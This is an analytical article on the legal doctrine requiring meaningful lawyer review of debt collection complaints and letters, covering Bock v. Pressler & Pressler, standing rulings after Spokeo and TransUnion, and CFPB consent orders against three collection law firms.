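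Eric Berman, a collection lawyer and an officer of the industry's bar association, objected to the courts' approach soon after the 2003 appeal. In *Why Changes Must Be Made to the Standards of Review*, Berman (2003) argued that creditors usually refer accounts in bulk as spreadsheets or data files, and that the courts were ignoring how modern commerce works. He also thought the courts were treating working law firms like lawyers who had only lent out their letterhead. Both of Miller's opponents regularly collected debts for clients. Berman preferred a test of whether lawyers took an active part and supervised sound procedures. He cited *Shapiro v. Riddle & Associates*, in which a firm won after following an eighteen-step process. One step was to confirm that an agreement between debtor and creditor authorized the collection, so even his favorable example involved more than checking names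 and balances.

The courts partly addressed the burden of review. The Second Circuit was willing to accept a summary if it contained enough information, and a lawyer who knows a store's standard agreement does not have to study it again for every customer. In Miller's case, the records already existed, and the first firm had used many of them.

Mauskopf borrowed a principle from Rule 11 cases: a court can punish a lawyer who signs a document without a proper inquiry, even if the document turns out by luck to be justified. Likewise, a lawyer who gives a false impression of review can be liable under the FDCPA even if the debt is valid. But she did not estimate how many wrong claims the extra reading would prevent or what it would cost, so we can't judge from her ruling whether the reading is worth the money for a $400 debt.

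The problem is harder for debt buyers, who often cannot get the original records. Mauskopf faulted Slamowitz for ignoring available records, so she did not have to decide what a lawyer should do when a client cannot get the originals.

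## Bock v. Pressler &amp; Pressler, where a complaint got four seconds

Midland Funding hired the New Jersey law firm Pressler & Pressler to sue Daniel Bock over a credit card account that had already had two other owners. The firm did not look at the card agreement or the contract that transferred the debt to Midland. The signing lawyer in the *Miller* litigation likewise had not looked at the agreement or the store's file. But Pressler & Pressler's computers also recorded exactly how long its lawyer had Bock's file open, which was four seconds.

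### One lawyer and 673 complaints

Three teams of non-lawyers handled Bock's account before a lawyer saw it: New Claims, Approve for Suit, and Summons and Complaint. The Approve for Suit staff repeated many of the checks from the two automated scrubs and compared each claim with the client's instructions, such as a rule against seeking finance charges on certain accounts. They also looked for unresolved "dispute codes". Judge McNulty could not tell what the firm meant by that term, though a note that the customer disputed the debt could have been one of the more useful items in the file.

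Ralph Gulko, the lawyer who compared the two screens and typed "GD" for each New Jersey complaint, also checked that 35 days had passed since the first letter. He looked beyond the screens only if something seemed unusual or incomplete. After he approved a complaint, the filing department's software made the last check and could raise an alert about a bankruptcy, a duplicate claim or an invalid address.

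Gulko went through 300 to 400 complaints on an average day and as many as 1,000 on some days. On October 20, 2011, the day he approved Bock's, he reviewed 673 and approved 663 (98.5%). At four seconds each, he would have finished all of them in about 45 minutes. If he had worked on nothing else for eight hours, he would have had at most 43 seconds per complaint, or 29 seconds on a day with 1,000.

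A high approval rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is careless. The earlier teams and scrubs had already removed many defective files, so most of those that reached Gulko should have passed his check. To judge his work, we would need to know how many defective files were still in the queue. His approval rate would be 98.5% whether there were 10 and he caught them all, or 100 and he caught at most a tenth. The judge's account doesn't give the reasons for the ten rejections or mention any later audit of the 663 approvals.

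### A two-part test for signed complaints

Most of the earlier cases were about letters, but Bock challenged only the complaint, not the letter he had received. McNulty found just one decision that examined a lawyer's review of a complaint in any depth, Judge Mauskopf's ruling in *Miller*. He agreed with her reasoning but preferred a more general rule, leaving later courts to work out the details case by case.

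Under McNulty's rule, a signed complaint is misleading unless the lawyer drafted it or carefully reviewed it before signing. By then, the lawyer must also have made an inquiry, reasonable under the circumstances, sufficient to believe in good faith that the facts support the claims and the law allows them. McNulty based this standard on Rule 11 and its New Jersey equivalent to avoid creating "a confusing parallel regulatory regime" for debt collectors.

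Gulko had not drafted the complaint, so the judge asked whether he had carefully reviewed it. The allegations and the demand for payment come to about 70 words. To finish them in four seconds, Gulko would have had to read more than 1,000 words a minute while also comparing the names and the amount with those on a second monitor. The judge pictured Gulko's eyes darting between the screens and concluded that this was not careful review.

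The complaint's wording supports that conclusion. Its first allegation wrongly called HSBC a defendant, an error the judge blamed on the firm's template. If the same wording appeared in other complaints, one attentive reading could have led the firm to correct them all.

The judge found that the review would have failed the second part of the test even if Gulko had read every word. No person or computer at the firm had checked the card agreement, which could have shown whether there was a legal basis for collecting from Bock, which state's law applied and whether the firm was suing in the right place. Nobody had looked at the assignment of the debt to Midland, even though the complaint began by alleging that Midland owned the account. Midland may well have owned it, but Gulko had made no inquiry that could support a belief either way.

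A reviewer can pass one part of this test and fail the other. A lawyer could proofread a complaint perfectly but know nothing about the debt, or know the debt thoroughly but sign a complaint against the wrong person.

### What the four seconds proved

The best-known line of the opinion is that "whatever reasonable attorney review may be, a four-second scan is not it." But the test sets no minimum review time. McNulty also saw nothing wrong with a process that relied almost entirely on software and non-lawyer staff, writing that "the FDCPA does not mandate drudgery or enshrine outmoded business methods."

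He even suggested that the four seconds might have mattered less if Gulko had learned the relevant contents of the agreement and the chain of ownership indirectly, but he did not say what would qualify. A lawyer might, for example, study the bank's standard agreement and the sale contract for a whole portfolio of debts, then confirm that the firm's software had correctly matched each account to both. The lawyer could then spend much less time on each file, though four seconds would still be too short to read the complaint.

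Review times are therefore more useful for disproving a review than for proving one. Four seconds is too short to read even a one-page document carefully, but a longer time would show only that the lawyer could have read it. If Gulko had spent the full 43 seconds looking at the same two screens, he would still have known nothing about the agreement or the assignment. A file can also stay open while the reviewer takes a phone call, and reviewers who know that someone will check the log can leave each file open longer.

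The log was still unusually good evidence, because Pressler & Pressler's computers had recorded the time spent on Bock's own file and Gulko accepted the figure under oath. Judges in the earlier cases had mostly worked from averages, such as the three seconds per account in *Nielsen*. In *Miller*, the two sides argued for years about what missing log entries meant.

### The firm's defense

Pressler & Pressler called its standardized method the "secret sauce" that gave it an advantage over other collection firms. It argued that consumer debt cases are simple, so forms and computers are sufficient. On appeal, it added that lawyers had designed the process, so Gulko could move quickly through "virtually identical" suits.

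The CFPB and FTC replied in their 2015 brief that a lawyer may delegate part of a review to a paralegal or a computer program, but only if the lawyer makes the final judgment that there is a valid debt. They took this principle from *Boyd v. Wexler*, a 2001 Seventh Circuit decision. In their view, Gulko made no such judgment in comparing the two screens.

The firm's argument has some merit, since a lawyer who has handled thousands of similar cases should need less time for the next one. But the suits were nearly identical because they came from one template. The facts that varied, such as the amount and the chain of ownership, came straight from the client, and nobody at the firm investigated them.

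The firm said it could trust the data because it had worked with Midland for years. The agencies accepted that a lawyer might sometimes reasonably rely on a client's summary, but said the lawyer has to decide whether it is reasonable in that case. They saw no sign that anyone at Pressler & Pressler had made that decision. The firm's experience with Midland was also a weak reason to trust the data, which came originally from HSBC and reached the firm through three transfers, each of which could have introduced errors.

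The firm also thought it could assume the debt was valid because Bock had not answered its letter. It cited the required notice, which warns that the collector will assume a debt is valid unless the consumer disputes it. The CFPB and FTC pointed out that people have many reasons for not replying, including mail that never arrives. They also argued that the law entitles consumers to this notice but does not let collectors treat silence as proof.

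Pressler & Pressler had better authority for its claim that debt collectors need not investigate a debt before trying to collect it, which several courts had held. The agencies did not say those courts were wrong. They answered that the decisions concerned a different question, because a collector that investigates nothing can still avoid misleading people if it doesn't imply that a lawyer has assessed the debt. The firm's complaint against Bock implied that a lawyer had done so.

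Court rules also let a lawyer allege something that is only "likely" to have support. McNulty explained that the lawyer must still make an inquiry first, because a good-faith belief cannot "simply be willed into existence", and must specifically identify such allegations. The complaint against Bock identified none.

McNulty had more sympathy for the idea that courts should supervise their own filings. Once a case is in court, a defendant can hire a lawyer, and a judge can reject a bad claim. A person already sued also can't be misled about whether a lawsuit is coming. McNulty said these arguments were "by no means frivolous", but he ruled against the firm because the Act bans "any" misleading means of collecting a debt and contains no exception for complaints. A complaint also has to reach the defendant, so he considered it a communication to the consumer. In 2015, while the firm's appeal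 was pending, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, confirmed in *Kaymark v. Bank of America* that the Act covers misrepresentations in court complaints.

This answer concerned the statute's wording and left open whether court supervision works. Supervision worked reasonably well for Bock, who asked for evidence and eventually settled for much less than the firm had demanded, but it gives far less protection to the many defendants who never respond.

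### The appeals court hears the case but does not decide it

The agencies told the Third Circuit that it did not need to specify the steps of a proper review, because a four-second review would fail "any conceivable standard". This argument was a sensible way to defend the judgment, but it gave other collection firms little idea of what kind of review would pass.

The judges heard the case on November 10, 2015. According to the law-firm blog Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, they suggested to Bock's lawyer that nothing in the complaint was false on its face, and they worried about how much review would be appropriate. Judge Chagares asked, "Aren't we skating on some thin ice?" Bock's lawyer answered that four seconds was "the functional equivalent of zero." Pressler's lawyer warned that a ruling for Bock would expose every creditor's lawyer to second-guessing.

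Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB files amicus brief in FDCPA case applying meaningful attorney involvement standard* (2015) mentions that an appeals court in Maryland had recently declined to adopt the doctrine.

The Third Circuit did not decide the issue in that appeal, because the Supreme Court was about to decide a case on who may sue in federal court. Article III of the Constitution requires a plaintiff to have standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. In *Spokeo, Inc. v. Robins* (2016), a man sued a people-search website over inaccurate information about him. The Supreme Court held that a "bare procedural violation" of a statute is not enough for standing if it causes no concrete harm. Publishing a wrong zip code, for example, would probably not hurt anyone. The Court added that an intangible harm can be concrete, and that judges should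 consider whether it resembles a harm that courts have traditionally recognized and whether Congress meant to make it grounds for a lawsuit.

In July 2016, the Third Circuit set aside the judgment in Bock's favor without ruling on the four-second review. Neither side had questioned Bock's standing to sue, but courts must raise the issue themselves if there is doubt. Judge Rendell (2016), in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP*, returned the case to McNulty to decide whether Bock had standing.

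### Whether the false impression was itself an injury

Pressler & Pressler argued that Bock had lost nothing. He did not deny owing the debt, and he had settled with a lawyer's help. He did not claim that the firm had sued for the wrong amount, in the wrong court or on behalf of the wrong creditor. If Gulko's review was poor, the firm said, it could have harmed only Midland, which might not have received the legal work it paid for.

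The CFPB's *Supplemental amicus brief* (2016) compared Bock with the plaintiff in *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman*, a 1982 Supreme Court case about housing discrimination. That plaintiff, a Black tester, posed as a renter to see whether a company would lie to her about vacancies. It did, and the Court let her sue even though she had never intended to rent and may have expected the lie. The CFPB argued that the FDCPA gives consumers a similar right to truthful information from debt collectors, so violating that right is itself an injury.

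McNulty (2017), in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP*, agreed that Bock had standing. He borrowed an example from a Texas judge to separate procedural violations from substantive ones. Suppose a law requires building managers to warn occupants of a fire promptly, over a loudspeaker and in set words. A manager who warns an occupant in person instead commits only a procedural violation. If another occupant gets no warning but smells the smoke and escapes unhurt, the violation is substantive, because that person was denied the protection itself. McNulty thought Bock was like the second occupant, because the firm had deprived him of truthful information rather than just giving it to him in the wrong form.

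McNulty also corrected the firm's description of the right. The FDCPA entitles a consumer not to be misled about whether a lawyer reviewed the complaint, but it does not entitle the consumer to that review. A consumer who wrongly believes the review took place might pay for a lawyer to match the creditor's supposed effort, or accept a bad settlement because hiring one costs too much. In McNulty's view, Bock did not have to show that he had suffered either harm.

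On May 25, 2017, McNulty announced that he would restore the judgment, including the $1,000 in damages the two sides had agreed on. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor noted that the firm could appeal again, since the Third Circuit had not ruled on whether the review was adequate. There appears to be no later published opinion in the case. McNulty's test is therefore the considered view of one trial judge and doesn't bind other courts.

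### Who can still sue

Other New Jersey judges were already reading *Spokeo* more strictly. The law firm Connell Foley's *Dismissals are Increasing in the District of New Jersey Under Spokeo* describes how, in January 2017, one judge dismissed a suit over a fee that a debt collector allegedly tried to charge for paying by credit card. McNulty and a colleague let similar suits proceed that year.

The Supreme Court tightened the rule in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit bureau, had wrongly marked thousands of people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Court held that the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses could sue over this, but that the other 6,332 could not, because their false alerts had stayed in the company's files. The Court also held that everyone who receives damages in a class action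 needs standing, and that a risk of future harm alone does not support a claim for damages.

The Third Circuit applied this approach to misleading collection letters in *Huber v. Simon's Agency* (2023). It compared the harm to fraud, in which a victim must rely on the false statement and suffer for it, so confusion was not enough for standing unless it led to further harm. In *Barclift v. Keystone Credit Services* (2024), the same court rejected a suit by a woman whose details a collector had shared with the company that mailed its letters. The court did not consider this close enough to the traditional wrong of making private facts public.

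A case can fail for lack of standing even after several years. In January 2023, Judge O'Hearn (2023) dismissed *Levins v. HRRG*, which had begun in 2017, after finding that the couple suing the debt collector lacked standing. The judge did not decide the couple's request for a class action or the company's request for judgment in its favor.

McNulty's 2017 reasoning would probably fail under *Huber*. He too likened the firm's conduct to fraud, but he did not require Bock to show that he relied on the false impression. Today Bock would have to identify something he did, or failed to do, because he believed a lawyer had reviewed his case. He hired a lawyer and paid $3,000, but he might have done the same if Gulko had reviewed the file properly.

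The standing rule also undercuts the FDCPA's objective test. A court can decide whether a document is misleading by imagining how the least sophisticated consumer would read it, but to sue in federal court, the recipient has to show an actual consequence. This is especially hard when the recipient didn't know that nobody had reviewed the document. Someone who ignored the complaint and lost by default would have to show that they would have fought the case if they had known. Most people would never find out how long the lawyer spent, since the figure in Bock's case came out only after he sued.

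These limits do not make nominal review lawful. State courts can also hear claims under the Act and are not bound by Article III, though each state has its own rules about who may sue. Someone whose wages were garnished for a debt they did not owe has an obvious injury, but they must still connect it to the missing review. Congress intended the Act to be "primarily self-enforcing", as the CFPB told the Third Circuit, but enforcement now depends more on public agencies, which can act without finding a consumer who can prove a personal loss.

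The CFPB settled its own case against Pressler & Pressler in April 2016, while Bock's appeal was still pending. According to insideARM's *Bock v. Pressler Returns; Court Rules Again for Plaintiff*, collection lawyers everywhere had read that settlement and changed their practices by 2017, regardless of how Bock's case turned out.

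## The review steps ordered for Hanna, Pressler and Forster &amp; Garbus

Unlike most consumers, the CFPB can find out how long a lawyer spent on a suit, because it can demand a firm's records and question its staff. Between 2014 and 2019 it accused three collection law firms of suing people without meaningful attorney involvement: Frederick J. Hanna & Associates in Georgia, Pressler & Pressler in New Jersey, and Forster & Garbus in New York. All three settled without admitting the accusations, and no court decided whether they were true. The settlements list the steps a lawyer must take before suing. Judges had mostly declined to write such a list.

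### What the CFPB alleged

The CFPB's *Complaint* (2014) against Hanna described a firm that ran "less like a law firm than a factory". Hundreds of support staff worked with 8 to 16 lawyers. The staff chose which accounts to sue on, calculated the principal, interest and lawyers' fees, drafted the complaints and put them in mail buckets for the lawyers. The firm filed more than 350,000 suits in Georgia from 2009 through 2013, and one lawyer signed about 138,000 of them in the first two years. The firm allegedly expected its lawyers to spend no more than a minute on each suit, which they spent checking spelling and grammar. At a minute each, 138,000 signatures would have taken 2,300 hours, more than half of two years' full-time work.

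Hanna also dropped more than 40,000 suits after serving them. The CFPB alleged that the firm routinely dropped suits when defendants responded, and that defendants with lawyers were almost four times as likely to have their cases dismissed. Some of the dropped cases may have been too expensive to pursue, and the CFPB did not say how many defendants owed nothing.

In the Pressler & Pressler settlement, the CFPB found that the firm's lawyers generally spent less than a few minutes on each case and sometimes less than 30 seconds, which is consistent with the four seconds spent on Daniel Bock's. According to Carlton Fields' *CFPB Sanctions Law Firm and Debt Buyer*, only 19 of the firm's more than 300 employees were lawyers. The CFPB also found that Pressler and one client, the debt buyer New Century Financial Services, had sued over accounts from portfolios they knew contained unreliable or false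 information. Joann Needleman, a lawyer who advises the collection industry, wrote that one of Pressler's two named partners owned New Century. If so, the firm was relying on data from its own partner's company.

The CFPB's *Complaint* (2019) describes two levels of legal review at Forster & Garbus. Software first screened accounts for bankruptcy, death, military service and expired time limits, and non-lawyers picked out those they considered "suit-worthy". Mark Garbus, a partner, then compared each draft complaint with the account data on two screens. He looked for "obvious" reasons not to sue, such as a recent payment, and generally approved more than 90% of the accounts. An associate then compared the printed complaint with the data in the same way and signed it. One former associate said this took "a minute or two".

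A second reviewer can catch something the first overlooked, such as a staff note about a recent payment. But neither could detect a wrong balance if it appeared in both the data and the complaint under review. Garbus's approval rate alone is also weak evidence of how well he reviewed, because the complaint against the firm doesn't give the number of bad files that reached him or the share that the associates rejected.

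In 2014 the firm sued on 45,621 accounts, and a single associate signed for 41,498 of them. At two minutes each, those would take about 1,383 hours, or two-thirds of a year of 40-hour weeks. That was possible, but because the associate also appeared in court frequently, it left little time for anything else. A former associate who signed 41,508 complaints over three years, almost certainly the same person, did not know whether the clients' information was accurate and considered the question outside his purview. His answer is stronger evidence than the two-minute figure that the review was nominal, meaning that he signed without really examining the files.

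The CFPB argued that Forster & Garbus had particular reason to doubt its clients because several had faced enforcement actions over their debts. One was Midland Funding, the company that sued Bock. But those actions began in July 2015 and continued into 2017, so the firm could have taken them into account in only some of the 99,000 suits it filed from 2014 through 2016.

### The documents a firm must hold

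In January 2016, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia made Hanna's settlement a court order in its *Stipulated Final Judgment and Order* (2016). Pressler's order followed in April, and Needleman described its language as largely identical. The Forster & Garbus case took longer, partly because it was on hold while the Supreme Court considered a dispute over the structure of another federal agency. It ended with the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York's *Stipulated Final Judgment and Order* (2023).

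Hanna may not sue or threaten to sue unless it has "original account-level documentation". The order defines this as papers the creditor or its agent gave the consumer, a complete transaction history the creditor or its agent created, or a copy of an earlier court judgment. A debt buyer's spreadsheet does not qualify. The table compares the documents Hanna needs with those Forster & Garbus needs for a credit card debt.

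| What the documents must show | Hanna, 2016 | Forster & Garbus, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the debt | Name and last four digits of the account number | The same, plus the last known address |
| How much | The claimed amount, leaving out payments after charge-off | The charge-off balance, plus later interest, fees, payments and credits |
| Contract terms | Only if the suit is for breach of contract | Always |
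| Use of the account | A signed document opening it, or a record of a purchase, payment or other use | The latest statement with a purchase, payment or balance transfer |
| Ownership, after a sale | A list of owners and an authenticated bill of sale for each transfer, referring to the particular debt | Every sale document since the original lender, with the date, both owners, the amount due and a reference to the particular debt |
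| Right to add interest or fees after charge-off | No separate proof | Proof that the contract and the law allow the higher amount |

The requirement in the last row would have helped Arthur Miller. The lawyer who sued him demanded fees that the card agreement provided for but Ohio law did not allow. The Forster & Garbus order requires a lawyer to check both the agreement and state law. The ownership documents would have mattered more to Bock, whose debt had been transferred to a new owner.

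For credit card debt, neither order requires a complete payment history, so a lawyer could still miss a payment that the bank failed to credit before charge-off. For other kinds of debt, such as student loans, Forster & Garbus must have the full transaction history or an itemized account of the debt before default.

A weakness of both orders is that they do not require the lawyer to read the consumer's letters or the creditor's customer service notes. Judge Mauskopf had treated such records as essential in Miller's case. Forster & Garbus must keep any complaints it receives about its lawsuits, but the order does not make reading them part of the lawyer's review.

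### What the signing lawyer must do

The firm must have the documents, and the lawyer named on the complaint must review them personally. For Hanna, this review duty covers the records showing the consumer's name, account number and amount, and the contract terms where they apply. It does not expressly cover the bills of sale or the proof that the consumer used the account, which the firm only has to possess. The 2023 order requires a Forster & Garbus lawyer to review all the listed documents, including these, and make sure that the complaint is consistent with them.

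The lawyer must also log in to the consumer's account through software that records the access. A missing log entry was hard to interpret in *Miller*, but under these orders it is itself a violation. Myers (2016), in *CFPB Penalizes Yet Another Debt Collection Law Firm*, understood the login requirement to apply to Pressler as well.

Three more checks concern the deadline for suing, bankruptcy, and the consumer's identity and current address, which determines the right court. For these, the lawyer can use a database or an automated scrub instead of researching each point by hand, provided the method is "proven to be historically reliable and accurate". In effect, the orders combine file-level review, in which the lawyer reads the contract and account records in each case, with process-level review, in which people test the tools used for these three checks.

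This division makes sense for bankruptcy, which is a matter of public record. It works less well for the deadline, which depends on which state's law applies and often on the date of the last payment. A program can subtract dates correctly and still give the wrong answer if the client supplied the wrong date. The orders also don't specify how accurate a method has to be, who must test it or how often.

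Finally, the lawyer must certify, in writing or in the firm's software, that the suit complies with the order. The certification attaches one person's name to the whole list, including the documents that a Hanna lawyer need not read. It could also become a routine click. If a lawyer certifies hundreds of suits a day, the certificates show that someone has accepted responsibility, but not that the lawyer found the mistakes.

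Neither order sets a minimum time for the review or limits how many suits a lawyer may sign in a day, so a lawyer could log in, scroll through the documents and certify within seconds. If the software records the times of both the login and the certification, the firm's records would reveal this, as they did in Bock's case. But the required record only has to show that the lawyer accessed the file, not which documents the lawyer opened or for how long. Neither order requires the firm to measure how many incorrect complaints its lawyers approve.

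The Hanna order also covers affidavits, the sworn statements that clients supply to prove a debt. The CFPB had alleged that many signers had no personal knowledge of the facts. Hanna may no longer submit an affidavit from someone who falsely claims to have reviewed the records, and it must examine each affidavit supplier's procedures once a year. Without these requirements, a careful lawyer could rely on an affidavit that a client's employee had signed without reviewing the records.

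Before filing, then, Hanna and Forster & Garbus have to establish that:

- the firm holds original records of the debt
- the signing lawyer has read them
- the lawyer's login left a record
- reliable checks found no expired deadline, bankruptcy or wrong address
- the lawyer has certified all of this

### Suits already in court

The Hanna order applied to future suits and gave the firm 90 days to adopt the new steps. Forster & Garbus also had to review its pending suits. It could not ask for judgment in any of them until it had certified that the documents and the lawyer's review met the new standard. After 60 days it had to take reasonable steps to pause most suits it had not certified, and after 120 days it had to ask the court to dismiss them. When it sought a default judgment, it also had to give the court the required documents unless a law or court rule prevented this.

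That last step helps because the judge in an undefended case otherwise has only the firm's word that a review took place. Pressler's order also restricted default judgments. Needleman found this puzzling because the state's own procedural rules might not require the same documents. Her objection is fair as a point about who makes court rules, but a missing review is most likely to do harm in a default judgment, since the defendant is not there to point out a mistake.

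The orders against Hanna and Forster & Garbus did not reopen cases the firms had already won or provide refunds to people they had sued. Needleman noted that Pressler's order also did not require the dismissal of any case or judgment.

### What happened when New York's courts asked for documents

Forster & Garbus had begun to hold more documents years before its settlement. The CFPB counted the accounts on which the firm had original or supporting documentation when it sued:

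| Year | Accounts sued on | With documents | Without documents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2014 | 45,621 | 8,958 (19.6%) | 36,663 |
| 2015 | 34,103 | 14,965 (43.9%) | 19,138 |
| 2016 | 20,006 | 15,113 (75.5%) | 4,893 |

The CFPB attributed the improvement in 2016 to rules from the Office of Court Administration, which runs New York's courts. Clients stopped sending accounts to the firm until they could supply enough information for it to sue and win judgments under those rules. The total number of suits fell by more than half over the two years. The entire drop was in suits without documents, as the number with documents increased.

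This is encouraging evidence for rules that apply when a plaintiff files suit or asks for judgment. A creditor that expects the court to refuse a claim without records has a reason to find them first, or not to pursue the account. The evidence also suggests that the records were easier to get than collectors sometimes imply, although some valid debts may have gone uncollected because the paperwork was missing.

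But these figures cover only one firm, come from an agency that was suing it, and don't isolate the effect of the court rules. The CFPB settled with several large creditors and debt buyers in 2015 and 2016, which may have changed what those companies sent to their lawyers. The CFPB also did not explain the earlier jump between 2014 and 2015. Connecticut's small claims rules also required documents, yet most of the defective filings that Aneja and colleagues examined there still ended in default judgment. A document rule probably has little effect unless creditors believe that someone will enforce it.

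Having more documents also didn't mean that more lawyers were reading them. In 2016 a single associate still signed for 18,173 of the 20,006 accounts. The CFPB alleged that for most accounts in the three-year period, the firm's lawyers signed without seeing billing statements, payment histories or contract terms in any form. Court rules can require a firm to attach a contract, but the court can't easily tell whether the lawyer has read it.

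### A few dollars per lawsuit

Hanna paid a $3.1 million penalty, or about $9 for each of its 350,000 suits. Pressler and its partners paid $1 million. According to Burr & Forman's *Do We Want the CFPB to Regulate the Practice of Law?*, Pressler filed more than 500,000 suits between 2009 and 2014, so the penalty was less than $2 per suit. New Century paid another $1.5 million.

Forster & Garbus paid $100,000 in installments, about $1 per suit, because the CFPB accepted that the firm could not afford more. The firm would owe another $3 million if a court found that it had misstated its finances. The order describes this sum as the discount for inability to pay, so the full penalty would have been $3.1 million, or about $31 per suit.

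If a proper review takes ten minutes and a lawyer's time costs the firm $60 an hour, each review costs $10. That is slightly more than Hanna's penalty per suit and ten times what Forster & Garbus paid per suit. Ten-minute reviews of Hanna's 350,000 suits would have taken about 58,000 hours, or the full-time work of six lawyers for five years. That would have been a large but not impossible expense for a firm with 8 to 16 lawyers.

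A firm comparing only the penalty with the price of review might therefore skip the review and risk getting caught. But the firms also had legal bills, and the orders stopped them from suing on accounts without documents, which had made up most of Forster & Garbus's business in 2014. For a firm that depends on volume, losing those accounts could easily cost more than the fine.

### The rule that neither side wanted

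The orders bind only the firms that agreed to them and people working with those firms. But in March 2016 the CFPB's director, Richard Cordray, told a bankers' association that other companies would be committing "compliance malpractice" if they did not look carefully to such orders for guidance, according to the blog FDCPA Defense (2016).

Collection lawyers thought this was an unfair way to make law. Sheldon Pressler, the firm's managing partner, said in insideARM's *Pressler and Pressler Offers Response* that the CFPB had invented its own interpretation and applied it retroactively. Needleman asked what lawyers should do if the Third Circuit approved the firm's methods in *Bock* and the CFPB still prohibited them. She also stressed that the CFPB had not found any consumer who was harmed or misled. The appeals court never ruled on Pressler's methods, so the conflict Needleman described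 did not arise.

Pressler also defended short reviews in American Banker's *Law Firm Responds to CFPB's Legal Action*, comparing its lawyer to a doctor who makes a quick diagnosis after a nurse has taken the patient's vital signs and history. An expert's quick judgment can be good if other people have prepared the case well. But the nurse in this comparison has examined the patient, while Pressler's staff and software had checked information from the client without seeing the records behind it. The lawyer was more like a doctor diagnosing someone from a form that an interested party filled in.

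A general rule could have answered the objection about fair notice. In May 2019, the month it sued Forster & Garbus, the CFPB proposed a safe harbor in section 1006.18(g). It would have protected a lawyer from liability if they drafted or reviewed a court paper, personally reviewed the information supporting it, and determined, to the best of their knowledge, that the law warranted the claims and that the factual allegations had evidentiary support.

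This wording came largely from Rule 11, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *The CFPB’s final collections rule* (2020) pointed out. It was much looser than the settlements. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Meaningful attorney involvement* (2019) contrasted it with the two 2016 orders, which specified the exact documents a firm must hold and a lawyer must review. The proposal didn't define "information", so a lawyer who had personally read a client's spreadsheet might have claimed the proposal's protection. The courts would have had to decide whether a spreadsheet amounted to evidentiary support.

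Consumer advocates called the proposal too lenient and feared that it would legitimize practices they wanted to stop. Most of the industry did not welcome it either. Representatives of the National Creditors Bar Association (NCBA) told the CFPB that the phrase "meaningful attorney involvement" does not appear in the FDCPA, according to the NCBA's *Ex Parte Summary* (2019). In its formal comments that September, the NCBA objected that the safe harbor in effect regulated how lawyers represent their clients. Other industry commenters questioned the CFPB's authority to create the safe harbor, or expected its vague terms to cause more lawsuits.

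The industry's position makes sense if it hoped to get rid of the doctrine altogether. A safe harbor would have given firms some protection but also written the CFPB's view of the law into a federal regulation. By then, another collection firm had beaten the CFPB at trial over the review of its letters, so firms had some reason to prefer the courts.

The CFPB dropped the provision in October 2020, and its final rule doesn't say how a lawyer must review a suit. The agency had wanted "to bring greater clarity to this issue", according to RegReport's *Final debt collection rule issued by CFPB* (2020), but most comments from both sides were negative. The CFPB still maintained that the doctrine had a valid basis in the Act's ban on misleading representations, and it predicted more litigation. Other firms therefore have the court decisions to go by, along with the detailed checklist written for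 Hanna, Pressler and Forster & Garbus.

### Whether the orders are still in force

The CFPB has since given up much of its enforcement work. In its *2025 Enforcement lookback*, it reported that it had dropped or withdrawn from 19 public cases that year and closed about 40% of its pending investigations. In 22 matters, it had also ended or changed orders or issued letters promising not to act.

The three law firms' cases do not appear to be among those dismissed or terminated. *CFPB Enforcement Actions Dismissed or Terminated Under Trump’s CFPB* (2026), by the advocacy groups Protect Borrowers, Consumer Federation of America and Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund, lists the affected cases up to July 13, 2026, and includes none of the firms. The injunctions against Hanna and Forster & Garbus are permanent, and both courts kept the power to enforce them. The CFPB's *Forster & Garbus,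 LLP* page still describes that firm's obligations and mentions no termination. The docket on the CFPB's *Pressler & Pressler, LLP, Sheldon H. Pressler, and Gerard J. Felt* page lists only the 2016 order and the firm's consent to it, although the order could still have expired on its own terms.

The orders could still end if the firms asked. In February 2026 a court terminated a 2015 judgment against Affinion, a seller of credit monitoring products, after several defendants requested it and the CFPB consented. In April 2025 the CFPB also dropped its case against the National Collegiate Student Loan Trusts, which it had accused of suing over debts they could not prove. Many of those trusts were Forster & Garbus clients.

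An order can also remain in force without anyone checking compliance. Hanna's scheduled compliance reports ended a year after its settlement, and it must file more only if the CFPB requests them. Forster & Garbus must keep its complaints, supporting documents and proof of review until at least January 2028 and produce them if the CFPB asks. The agency seems unlikely to ask, since Goodwin's *Debt Collection And Debt Settlement* (2026) predicted even fewer debt-collection cases as the agency continues to shrink.

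## Weltman and Felberbaum, which the law firms won

In 2017 the CFPB sued Weltman, Weinberg & Reis, a collection law firm in Ohio, over its letters to debtors. The firm went to trial and won, although it admitted that its lawyers had not looked at each account before the letters went out. It argued that they had checked the process. Five years later, Mandarich Law Group won an appeal in New York over a review that may have taken less than a minute. In that case, the firm's lawyer swore that he had checked the file itself.

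### What Weltman's lawyers did

Weltman collected for up to 7,000 creditors and took a share of what it recovered. Clients sent account data, outside vendors scrubbed it, and the firm's computers mailed a letter to each remaining debtor with a valid address within two or three days. The firm sent 4.2 million demand letters between July 2011 and October 2017, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Weltman, Weinberg & Reis Co., L.P.A.* (2018).

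The letter had "Attorneys at Law" under the firm's name at the top and ended with the firm's name instead of an individual lawyer's signature. It gave the balance, asked the reader to call, and explained the right to dispute the debt. It identified the sender as a debt collector and did not mention a lawsuit.

The firm's lawyers did not form a judgment about whether any particular debt was valid or whether to write to any particular debtor. Instead, they:

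- vetted each client's reputation and procedures, and obtained its warranty that the debts were valid
- sampled account documents to check interest, fees, default terms, arbitration clauses and deadlines for suing
- set the criteria for the scrubs
- wrote and approved the letter templates
- wrote the firm's policies, trained and supervised its staff, and audited their work

Judge Donald Nugent found that this made the lawyers "meaningfully and substantially involved in the debt collection process". He reasoned that there is no fixed test. In his view, a lawyer who reads the debtor's file or judges the individual debt has done enough, but a firm can also show involvement in other ways, depending on all the circumstances. Weltman's lawyers had answered many of the legal questions before any letter went out and turned their answers into rules that staff and software could apply.

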